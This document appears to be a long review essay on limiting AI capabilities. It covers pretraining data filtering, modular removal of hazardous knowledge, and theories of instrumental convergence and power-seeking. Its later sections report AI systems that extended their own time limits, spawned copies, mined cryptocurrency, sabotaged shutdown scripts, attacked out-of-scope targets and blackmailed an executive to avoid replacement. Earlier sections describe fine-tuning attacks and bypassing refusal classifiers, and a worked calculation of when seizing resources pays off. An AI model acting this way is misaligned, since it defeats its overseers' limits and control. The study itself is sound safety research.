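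The simplest definition would go by purpose, but it would also be the easiest to abuse, since any company could call its general model a medical assistant. Yudkowsky's definition goes by training data, which inspectors could check if they had access to it. AlphaFold 2 would pass, because it learned from protein sequences and shapes. But much of what biologists know is recorded only in articles written in ordinary language. A system would have to read those articles to use that knowledge, and learning to read them would begin to give it the general abilities that the treaty was supposed to exclude.

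## Whether dangerous abilities can be removed and useful ones kept

A developer could train an AI on nearly everything except a few dangerous subjects. The system would still be general but would lack certain abilities. It might avoid Bostrom's dilemma if the harmful abilities can be removed without losing too many of the useful ones. Researchers have begun to measure how well the two can be separated, mostly in small models.

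### Drexler's empty learner

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) proposed separating what an AI knows from its ability to learn. He meant the method as a stopgap for a period when AI can already improve itself, nobody understands how it works inside, companies will use it anyway, and the control problem remains unsolved.

1. Developers have an AI rewrite an AI to be as small as possible while still passing tests of how well it learns new subjects. (MDL stands for minimum description length, the length of the shortest adequate description of a system.)
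2. Facts take up space, and the system can learn them again later, so the rewriting removes them.
3. Developers teach each copy of the empty learner one subject and control what information it gets. One copy might learn to design hypersonic aircraft without learning anything about language or politics.
4. They can then shrink each specialist again so that it can't learn anything more, or restart it from the same saved state before every task so that it remembers nothing from the last one.

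The empty learner resembles a baby, who knows no words but can learn any language. It can't guess the words, however clever it is. Drexler asks whether its guesses would produce a dictionary of Chinese, English, Klingon or Chicomuceltec (an extinct Mayan language). Most of biology can't be guessed either, and neither can some of chemistry, because it depends on quantities such as the mass of the electron. This is a good answer to Bostrom's most extreme case, in which a superintelligence works out human society from possible laws of physics, but a weaker answer to his peptide example, in which the system starts with some real data. Drexler concedes that once a system has a sample of everyday knowledge about the world, it may be "extraordinarily hard to judge" what else it could infer.

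Drexler expects the shrinking to remove plans as well, because a plan for acting in the outside world has to contain facts about that world, and the learner doesn't need those facts to learn. A hostile AI might hide a plan inside a part the learner does need, but Drexler replies that the rewriting could replace that part with a simpler one that does the same job, without anyone having to understand the old one. This works only if the AI doing the rewriting isn't hostile, and he assumes that developers can go back to an earlier version that is still harmless.

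Today's language models learn to reason largely from text that people have written, so they learn facts about the world along with the skill. But the program that trains them starts with almost no such facts, as Drexler noted of the learning systems of his day. Developers can therefore try a rough version of his third step by choosing the training text.

### A model that never studied dangerous biology

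O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with hazardous biology. They trained several language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a network stores what it has learned). They trained some models on the unfiltered text, and for the others they first removed documents that might contain information useful for making a biological weapon.

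An AI listed key terms from 24,453 documents on such subjects, and a simple search flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The stricter filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8 percent of those in the main stage of training. In a milder version, which the researchers used only in the final stage, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored nearly half of them. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as the training.

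The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. Random guessing among the four options would score about 25 percent, but always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In a second test, the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

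The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test. On multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models with circuit breaking, which scrambles how a finished model processes a dangerous subject. The filtered models showed no noticeable loss on general tests of common sense, reading and 53 subjects outside the filtered area.

The researchers then attacked the models with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new text. Anyone with a copy of a model can fine-tune it, and earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the material filtered out of their training data. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models no dangerous biology. One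 would expect this if circuit breaking only hides knowledge and filtering prevents a model from acquiring it.

O'Brien and colleagues don't think 10,000 training steps is very many. The attack used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training, and somebody who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. They expect an attacker to have more trouble getting good material than running the steps, since the makers of WMDP reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and tests.

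The defence was much weaker when the missing facts were in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the summary of a scientific paper. Given the summary, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the text, a person can usually find it too, so the model adds little. That seems right for one short summary, but it is less reassuring if the person needs to combine a hundred papers, because the filtered model keeps its general ability to read and reason.

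Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training and found that some of the resulting models were easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge found in a few documents, but not tendencies that a model can pick up almost anywhere. If so, these methods are poorly suited to the earlier invented example of a drug designer that needs chemistry but not persuasion. Developers can filter out chemistry papers far more easily than everything people have written to persuade each other.

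### Anthropic's filters

In the same month, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, and the model's score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent. They call this a 33 percent reduction, because the model lost 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which it had beaten guessing. Its scores on harmless tests did not fall significantly. But the model kept two-thirds of its advantage over guessing, and because that advantage was small to begin with, the result is weak evidence about how filtering would affect a model that knows the subject well.

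They also found it hard to decide what to remove. A large model following written instructions was their best classifier on test documents written by an AI. But when they used it to double-check a smaller classifier's choices, the resulting filter slightly raised the hazardous score. Real documents evidently differ from the AI-written ones, and "harmful" is hard to define in written instructions.

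Outsiders can't easily find out how much AI companies filter their training data. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune (2025) that large companies could certainly filter it but are "incredibly secretive" about their training. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for a model whose weights anyone can download.

Filtering whole documents also discards useful text, since an article about indoor farming may mention food poisoning in only one sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the words about the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to keep biology, which is closely related. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, and in one answer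 to a user it described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". The filtering made it slightly worse at biology but no worse at less related subjects.

The researchers measured the loss by how much computing power an ordinary model needs to predict medical text as well as the filtered model does. It needs only about one seven-thousandth of the computing power used to train the filtered model. When they filtered whole documents instead, it needed about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

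Removing dangerous knowledge from a model can make it easier to control, even though it may be less able to recognise a dangerous question. Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions. The model that had never seen the medical words refused such questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and refused ordinary requests no more often. The researchers think it learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It could not reliably tell one medical subject from another, so developers couldn't easily teach it to refuse questions about infections but answer questions about the brain.

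### Knowledge in a detachable part

Another approach is to let the model learn the dangerous subject, but only in a part that developers can remove. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the method and tried it on virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. It used just 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to direct the learning. After the removal, and even after some retraining on virology, the model's prediction error had risen nearly six times as much on hazardous biology as on ordinary web pages.

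Shilov, Cloud and colleagues improved the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They reserved a small share of each layer of a network for biology and trained the network on Wikipedia.

1. When it reads an article that is clearly about biology, only the reserved part changes.
2. When it reads one that clearly isn't, the reserved part is off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
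3. When nobody is sure, the whole network learns in the usual way.
4. After training, the researchers set the reserved part to zero.

The third step is less risky than it looks. In a separate test with children's stories in English and Spanish, the researchers left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. The part of the model they kept learned only as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would learn from about one million. Once the reserved part knows some Spanish, the model relies mostly on that part to process further Spanish text, so most of the learning happens there too. Filtering offers no such protection against the documents it misses.

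The Wikipedia model was small, with 254 million parameters. Attackers needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning to restore its biology knowledge, about the same as for a strictly filtered model. They needed 13 million for a model that had learned biology normally and then gone through unlearning, which is meant to erase knowledge after training. The method used on the Wikipedia model makes training on everything else about 5 or 6 percent less efficient.

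*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its model has a removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. Developers can switch each module on or off, so one training run yields sixteen versions. A vetted laboratory could have a version with virology while everyone else gets one without it. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, removing a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company hasn't used the method in any product and isn't sure it ever will.

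Roland and colleagues report that removal gets more effective as models grow, but they mean compared with an ordinary model of the same size. Their larger models were still better than their smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed to lack. This matters because whether a model is dangerous depends on its absolute level of ability. Suppose removing virology sets a model back to where an ordinary model would be after a hundredth of the training. A later model with a thousand times as much training and the same proportional setback would know more virology after the removal than the first model did before it. In these experiments the setback did grow with model size, but not fast enough to make larger models worse at the removed subjects than smaller ones.

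All these models are also far smaller than the ones companies sell, and most of the results measure how well a model predicts text, which is only loosely related to what the model could help somebody do.

### Would a stronger reasoner fill the gaps?

These experiments don't test Bostrom's fear that a strong reasoner would infer what its developers withheld, because the models are weak reasoners and the questions are mostly factual.

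Some evidence supports his milder point that knowledge doesn't divide neatly by topic. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a 2019 language model trained on English web pages, learned basic French from phrases scattered through those pages. Shilov and colleagues found that a model trained on Wikipedia without its biology articles knew more biology than one trained without the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well. In both cases the filter missed information that was in the data, so neither model had to deduce anything. But a more capable model would learn more from the same leftover information.

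How much filtered knowledge a model could work out for itself depends on the kind of fact. An engineer who knows mechanics can work out that a certain bridge will collapse. But if her theory allows three outcomes for an experiment, she has to run the experiment or read about it to learn which one occurs. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology seems to be like this, which makes filtering more likely to work. It also means that a filtered model becomes much more dangerous once it can search the web or direct a laboratory.

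A commenter on Roland and colleagues' work asked whether removal will still be useful when models can keep learning and derive the knowledge they lack. The reply was that a person would first have to feed such a model enormous amounts of virology, which the company running it could notice. Deriving the knowledge would also take more computing power than having it from the start. This is a reasonable defence of filtering as an obstacle, at least for models that stay on a company's own computers. It doesn't help once people can download the model and run it unobserved. Bostrom's advice not to rely on withheld information as the main check on a superintelligence still applies, and O'Brien and colleagues present filtering as one layer of defence among several.

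Chen and colleagues also suggest using filtering against misalignment, by removing papers that describe how an AI could deceive its developers or cheat in training. A model that had never read them might be less able and less inclined to do these things. None of these experiments tested this, and it looks harder than removing virology, because a system that can plan and understands people could probably reinvent the basic idea of telling its supervisors what they want to hear.

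### When repair and attack need the same skill

Software is a harder case than biology. Suppose a program sets aside space for a 100-letter name but never checks the name's length. A longer name will overwrite whatever the computer has stored next to that space, and an attacker may be able to use this to take control of the machine. A programmer can fix the flaw by adding a line of code that checks the length, but both the programmer and the attacker first have to notice that the check is missing.

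Once a flaw is found, an attacker has to turn it into a working break-in and avoid getting caught, while a defender has to write a repair and persuade people to install it. But defenders often build a working break-in too, because it proves the flaw is real and shows how urgent the repair is. So a system that could find flaws but not exploit them would be less useful for defence.

Roland and colleagues could remove their cybersecurity module, but this takes knowledge away from both defenders and attackers. It also leaves the model's general programming skill in place, and a good enough programmer can find flaws by reading code carefully. A developer can't withhold evidence of these flaws the way it can withhold experimental results in biology, because the flaws are in the code itself. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the work that some abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge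 that no method can separate them cleanly.

An AI that finds flaws in important software becomes useful and dangerous at similar levels of ability, and a developer can reduce the danger more by changing the precautions than by changing the model. If the people who maintain a program can use a strong flaw-finder for three months before anyone else, they can repair much of what it finds, so the system is less dangerous when it reaches the public. This is a good argument for releasing it to defenders first, although the benefit depends on people installing the repairs in time.

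In 2026 the leading developers tried to control access. Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview and later sold one model with different safeguards under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI limited the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra.

These measures don't remove the ability. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, so either one could do anything the other can if its safeguards were removed. Roland and colleagues describe refusals and the classifiers that screen requests as layers on top of knowledge the model still has. A user may find a wording that gets past them, and someone who steals the model can run it without the classifiers and train away the refusals.

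The difference matters even more if the model is misaligned. A model trained to refuse is safe only as long as it keeps behaving as trained, and developers can't count on that if they are unsure of its goals. Stunting doesn't depend on the model's goals in this way. Restricting access can raise the danger threshold, but it leaves the model's capability unchanged.

### Narrow tools that are dangerous in their own field

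A system with only one ability can still do harm if that ability is dangerous. AlphaFold is harmless on its own largely because knowing a protein's shape is far from enough to make a weapon. Other biological tools help people design new molecules, and some of the same abilities can be used to design harmful ones.

Jonas Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) compares biological design tools with language models. He expects language models to make existing knowledge available to more people, including those with little training. He expects design tools to mostly help people who already have expertise, but these tools could increase the worst harm those people can cause, so the narrower system may contribute to a worse disaster.

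In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues tested a program that looks for new medicines and normally avoids poisonous molecules. They had it look for poisonous ones instead, and in less than six hours it proposed 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of these molecules. A list of candidates is far from a weapon, because somebody has to obtain the ingredients and do the laboratory work without getting caught.

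Like AlphaFold, these tools won't act against their users. But a developer who wants to prevent misuse can't remove the dangerous knowledge from a tool that needs most of it to work. The remaining options are to leave out the most hazardous training examples, if the tool works well enough without them, and to control who uses it.

Narrow tools can also undo the removal of knowledge from general models. Suppose a company deletes the virology module from a language model and then lets the model operate other software, including a biological design tool. The language model can interpret a request, run the tool and explain the output, much as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions when given the relevant text. Drexler warned in 2015 that people could build risky systems out of safe components. In this case the design tool is already risky, and the language model makes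 it easier to use.

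## Whether a limited system would seek more resources

Restricting an AI's hardware or knowledge makes it safer only while the restriction lasts. People can undo it, as when a company connects a filtered model to a biological design tool. The system might also have a reason to undo it, because more computing power and knowledge would help with almost any job. If limited systems regularly try to escape their limits, a developer who builds one below the danger threshold can't count on it staying there.

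### Why a limit can be an obstacle

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that advanced AI systems will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers act to prevent it. Omohundro, a computer scientist, calls these tendencies drives, but they don't require any emotion. Bostrom finds the word misleading for this reason, and writes in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, although people with very different aims all do it to avoid trouble.

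Omohundro gives the example of a robot that values only chess. Unlike an ordinary chess program, which considers only moves on the board, this robot considers anything it could do in the world. If somebody switches it off, it plays no more games, so it has a reason to prevent this. More energy and matter would help it play better, and it has no particular concern for whoever owns them now. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro considers blocking such a system's access to its own code. He expects it to treat the barrier as another problem to solve. Even if its designers gave it a revulsion to changing itself, it could build a second program to do the forbidden calculations.

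Bostrom generalised the idea and called it instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Two of the means on his list, greater intelligence and more resources, are what stunting withholds. But he attaches conditions to both. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, especially if acquiring it takes time and storage. Intelligence can also stop being useful, as it does for the sea squirt, which digests part of its own brain after fixing itself to a rock for life. An agent with no easy way of gathering resources may find that the effort isn't worth it. Bostrom expects the motive to be strongest in a system with open-ended goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence. A stunted AI is usually far from that position, unless it can improve itself.

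Yudkowsky applied the argument to limited systems in *Limited AGI* (2017), a page he edited for Arbital. An AI that only does tasks of limited scope may need only limited powers, which he considers a real advantage. But gaining more power is useful at so many points in a task that developers would have to prevent it "all over the place." Suppose people ask an assistant to organise a conference. More computing power would help it compare hotels, predict attendance and check the contracts. A rule against renting extra computers for the hotel search would not stop it from renting them for the other two jobs. Yudkowsky would rather have a system that never looks for ways to gain power than one that looks for them and has to be stopped.

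### How much risk is worth taking

An invented example makes the motive easier to measure. Suppose an AI has *r* units of computing power and completes its task with probability 1 − e^(−*r*), so that each extra unit helps less than the one before. It can try to seize one more unit. With probability *p* its operators catch it and shut it down, and the task fails. If it cares only about the task, the attempt is worthwhile when

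(1 − *p*)(1 − e^(−(*r*+1))) > 1 − e^(−*r*).

A tightly limited system with half a unit of resources succeeds 39 percent of the time, and one more unit would raise this to 78 percent. Trying to get that unit is worthwhile for the system if the risk of being caught is below about 49 percent. A system with three units already succeeds 95 percent of the time and would reach only 98 percent with another, so trying is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 3 percent. The tighter limit makes the motive much stronger, because the limited system would gain more from an extra unit and lose less if caught.

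A limited AI is also less likely to succeed in getting more resources if getting past the barrier takes skill. A well-designed security system might catch a weak AI 80 percent of the time and a strong one only 2 percent of the time. But if the barrier is a number in a settings file that any program can edit, and the operators notice one change in ten whoever makes it, the weak AI is as likely to succeed as the strong one.

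| Barrier | Risk for the weak AI (accepts up to 49%) | Risk for the strong AI (accepts up to 3%) | Which AI has reason to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security system | 80% | 2% | The strong one |
| Settings file | 10% | 10% | The weak one |

Stunting an AI removes its reason to seek more resources in the case of the security system, but creates one in the case of the settings file. The same reduction in computing power can therefore make an attempt more or less likely, depending on how the developers enforce it.

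With the settings file, the weak AI would take one unit and then another, because with 1.5 units it should still accept a risk of up to 15 percent. It would stop at 2.5 units, where it should accept a risk of only 5 percent. The stopping point changes if each unit also makes the AI better at avoiding detection. Bostrom expects something similar on a far larger scale, because better technology keeps making further resources easier to collect.

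Other assumptions would change the numbers. If the task is impossible with fewer than ten units, a system with half a unit gains nothing from one more. A system also has to think of stealing resources before it can weigh whether to try, and Bostrom notes that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise what would help them. Most importantly, the AI in the example has no objection to stealing. One that also cared about obeying its operators would need a larger gain before it tried to steal.

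### What the theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to replace such examples with general proofs. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) imagine a universe divided into regions. An agent cares about the final state of some regions and is indifferent to others, but it can spend resources in any of them. Some actions return more resources than they use up, as a solar panel eventually produces more energy than it took to make. They call a plan with this kind of net gain a "cheap lunch". Resources only add to what the agent can do, so taking a cheap lunch in a region it doesn't care about can never leave it worse off. It will leave that region alone only if it has a specific reason to.

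This weakens the hope that a powerful AI would ignore people because it had no interest in them. It applies less to a limited AI, which may lack the energy to build the first solar panel. The model also leaves out operators who would switch the agent off if they caught it building one. The risk of being switched off made the strong system in the earlier example hold back.

The best-known results are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function scores how good each state is, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

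They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards relative to earlier ones, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) excludes the reward for the agent's current state. Suppose every state gets a random reward between 0 and 1. If the agent can never leave its state, the state's power is 1/2, the average of one random reward. If it can choose between two states and stay in the one it picks, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards.

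The main argument is about symmetry. Suppose a robot can end up switched off, in the library or in the garden. The rewards are 1, 2 and 3, but nobody knows which outcome gets which reward. Being switched off gets the highest reward in only two of the six possible assignments. In the other four, the robot does best by staying on. With a thousand places to go instead of two, being switched off would be best in only one of every 1,001 assignments. Turner and colleagues prove that something like this holds in many environments, for any set of rewards, provided the agent cares about its average reward over the very long run. In their Pac-Man example, most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's real score, make it best to avoid the ghosts, because a dead player can't do anything else.

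The proof covers only optimal policies in finite environments, and a stunted AI is by design far from optimal. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to extend to real systems that learn, but they haven't proved it. The agent must also give weight to future rewards. When *γ* is 0, it considers only its next reward, and in their main example it is then equally likely to choose the path with more options and the path with fewer. This supports the idea of limiting how far ahead a system looks.

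"Most reward functions" here means most ways of rearranging the rewards, but developers don't assign rewards at random. A developer who rewards a robot for switching off when told to deliberately chooses an unusual assignment. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage bad forms of power-seeking. They also describe an environment where gaining power is a detour for most reward functions, and say that nobody yet understands formally when gaining power in their sense takes it away from others.

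### Useful to have but not worth getting

Omohundro's short version of the argument, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), is that if more resources would help you play better chess, you should try to get more. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to this kind of inference. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. An agent sent to fetch a quart of milk as quickly as possible has no use for a better brain or a stockpile of energy, since getting either would delay the milk.

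Gallow then asks what to expect of a rational agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that it is more likely than chance to choose options that leave less to luck, options that preserve its desires, and options that give it more choices later. He finds no such bias towards survival, greater intelligence or resources. Some people reply that these things would have very little downside for a superintelligence. He answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the agent's desires.

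His third bias matters most here, because resources are mainly useful for what they make possible later. As he says, having more choices isn't the same as having more resources, but computing power and money often give an agent more choices. So Gallow and his opponents seem to disagree less than his list suggests, at least about an agent that makes a long series of decisions. His objection about the downsides of acquiring resources still applies, and the example above depends on it. The AI with three units would find a fourth useful but still shouldn't risk more than 3 percent to get it.

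*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that agents usually have several goals and won't always pursue one at the expense of the rest. This fits today's language models better than Omohundro's robot does. A model trained to write programs, follow instructions and avoid harm may decline a small gain at programming if getting it requires breaking into somebody's computer.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to defend the part of the original idea he thinks is right. He says that one position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. In the clearest case, where everything the agent could do from the weaker position falls well inside what it could do from the stronger one, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes prefers the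 stronger position and will accept a small enough risk to reach it. Information also counts as a kind of power, because an agent that receives free information can always ignore it and act as it would have before.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to say which option gives an agent more power. Tarsney proves this with an example in which an agent faces ten possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4 and leaves the others at 1/12 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should take the first option, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance instead of 1 in 9. Someone who doesn't know what the agent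 wants therefore can't tell which option it will choose.

Tarsney thinks the theory predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since such power would help with almost any goal. This is good news for limited systems. A theorem prover with one small server can't gain that much power in a single step, so its behaviour depends much more on its particular goals and the resources each option requires. The exception, again, is a weak system that can improve itself.

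An AI could also want some power without wanting all of it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with states, which seek power but don't usually destroy every rival, partly because they may care a little about people elsewhere. A limited AI might likewise take a few extra hours of computing time and stop there. It would still have broken its limit, but it would be much less dangerous than the systems Omohundro describes.

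### Tasks that end

Bostrom argues that an AI might seek more resources even if developers replaced its open-ended goal with a task it could finish. An AI told to make exactly 32 paperclips, for example, could never be completely sure that it had made 32, all to the right specification. It could use more resources to count them again, then to test the counting machine, and so on. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but if checking had no downside for the AI, even a tiny gain would make another check better than stopping.

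The reply depends heavily on further checks carrying no risk or penalty. Suppose the AI is 99 percent sure it has finished, and one more check would make it 99.9 percent sure. If it would have to steal computing power for that check, the theft is worthwhile only if the risk of being shut down before it finishes is below about 0.9 percent. The next check would make it 99.99 percent sure, so the risk would have to be below about 0.09 percent. A modest chance of getting caught, or a small built-in penalty for using energy, would soon make it stop. Bostrom's point therefore applies best to an AI so powerful that nobody can impose a penalty on it.

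Grace's reading-group notes on this part of the book, *Superintelligence 12*, mention other ways to weaken the motive, including risk aversion, short time horizons and goals that take few resources to achieve. Participants suggested limiting the AI's energy use, its computation, or how far from its workshop it may act. One thought the AI should settle for about 90 percent certainty. Another pointed out that people usually look for an answer that is good enough, and a third said nobody would pay the electricity bill of a machine that never stopped optimising.

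An AI that accepts any good-enough plan has no reason to keep checking its work forever. But a plan to seize a data centre would also be good enough if it made success 99 percent certain. The AI would have no reason to prefer that plan to an honest one that works 95 percent of the time, and no reason to avoid it. Its developers would still need a way to stop it from choosing the rare plans that succeed by alarming means.

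### Choosing at random from the good plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed such a method in *Quantilizers* (2016). Developers start with a set of plans they consider fairly safe on average, such as the plans a person would suggest, and a probability for each. The system ranks the plans by how well it expects them to work, then picks at random from the best fraction *q*, such as the top 1 percent, in proportion to their original probabilities.

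This gives a guarantee for any kind of harm that can be measured as a cost of zero or more:

expected cost ≤ (expected cost of the original plans) / *q*.

Throwing away the worst 99 percent of plans multiplies the probability of each remaining plan by 100, so nothing can become more than 100 times as likely as it was.

Suppose someone wants a large simulation finished by Friday, and one in a million of the plans people might suggest involves stealing computing power. If theft would get the job done fastest, a system that always picks the best plan would steal every time, while a quantilizer with *q* at 1 percent would steal at most once in 10,000 times. The quantilizer's safety comes from how rarely people would suggest theft, so it doesn't need a way to identify theft as wrong.

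The guarantee weakens as the work gets harder. If only one in a billion human plans would solve a problem, a quantilizer needs a *q* of about one in a billion to find such plans reliably. The bound on the probability of theft is then 1,000, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. A quantilizer can do ordinary work better than people usually do it, and perhaps some useful safety research, but it offers little protection when the task is as far beyond people as designing molecular machines.

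Repetition also weakens the bound. A risk of one in 10,000 per plan grows to nearly 10 percent over 1,000 independent plans. If the system picks from the top 1 percent separately at each of three steps, a harmful sequence could become up to a million times as likely (100 × 100 × 100), so choosing whole plans at once is safer. The bound also depends on the original plans being as safe as developers think. A model that imitates people imperfectly might suggest theft once in a thousand times instead of once in a million, and the bound for *q* = 1 percent would then rise from one in 10,000 to one in ten.

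Taylor's method is a partial alternative to stunting, because it limits how hard a system searches without restricting its knowledge or hardware. Yudkowsky calls such ideas "mild optimization" and considers them a very general kind of limitation. He would also like systems to have "taskishness", meaning that every part tries to do only a bounded amount. This would address the problem with the conference assistant, whose subtasks each gave it a reason to rent more computers. Nobody has yet shown how to train a capable model so that all its internal searches are bounded in this way.

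### What real systems have done

In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI described a system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote papers about the results. *The AI Scientist* (Lu et al., 2024) reports that some of its experiments took longer than the time limit. In one case the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making its program faster. In another run its code kept starting new copies of itself until somebody intervened.

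In this real case, an AI tried to remove a limit on its resources without being asked. But the limit was in code that the system could edit, and editing code was its job. A human programmer whose experiment ran out of time would often extend the limit too. As with the settings file in the earlier example, even a weak system has reason to try. Sakana's researchers recommended running such systems in a sandbox, a closed environment that strictly limits what a program can reach.

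*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report, describes how a team connected with Alibaba trained an agent called ROME to use computer tools, rewarding it when it completed tasks. The company's firewall raised alarms about the training servers. The team first suspected an outside intruder or a configuration error, but found that the suspicious traffic coincided with periods when the agent was running code. The team reported that ROME had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to do either.

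ROME's cryptocurrency mining is good evidence that training can lead an agent to use resources without being asked, but only weak evidence that the agent was seeking resources. Mining does fit Omohundro's prediction in that cryptocurrency is money, and money is useful for almost anything. But the report gives no sign that ROME planned to spend the money or that mining helped with any of its tasks. An agent that tries many commands during training may start mining because examples of it are common online. The only account of the incident is also a short one by the developers themselves.

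Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran more than 100,000 controlled trials with thirteen language models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026). They gave each model a series of simple mathematics problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that the computer would shut down before it had finished. Some models changed the shutdown program so that they could keep working. How often this happened varied greatly with the model and the wording of the instructions, but one model interfered in up to 97 percent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

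Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of this test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had been instructed to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without being told which took priority. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, it stopped interfering. For that model, confusion about its instructions is a better explanation than a wish to survive. It is a weaker explanation for the model that interfered 97 percent of the time, although that model may simply have put too much weight on finishing.

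In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported a test of much stronger models. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were simulated, and the testers had switched off OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber requests. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison does not support the hope that more capable systems will break limits less often because they have less need to.

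The most serious known case happened outside a simulation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later paused some of its training. *Brief independent investigation*, published in August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers.

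### Finishing a task and seeking power

According to METR, the agents sought information that would help them do well on the test. Information is a resource, and they crossed a boundary to get it, as instrumental convergence predicts. But METR doesn't describe agents seeking power for later use, regardless of what the test required. The same is true of the time limit at Sakana and most of the shutdown tests. In each case, the limit was an obstacle to finishing the system's current task.

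There is some evidence that models may try to survive for reasons other than finishing a task. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed models in an invented company, where they read emails showing that an executive planned to replace them. Several models threatened to reveal the executive's affair, even in versions where the company's aims didn't conflict with the goal they had been given. But the researchers had arranged the scenario so that blackmail was almost the only way to avoid replacement, and models trained on many stories about threatened machines may have been following a familiar plot.

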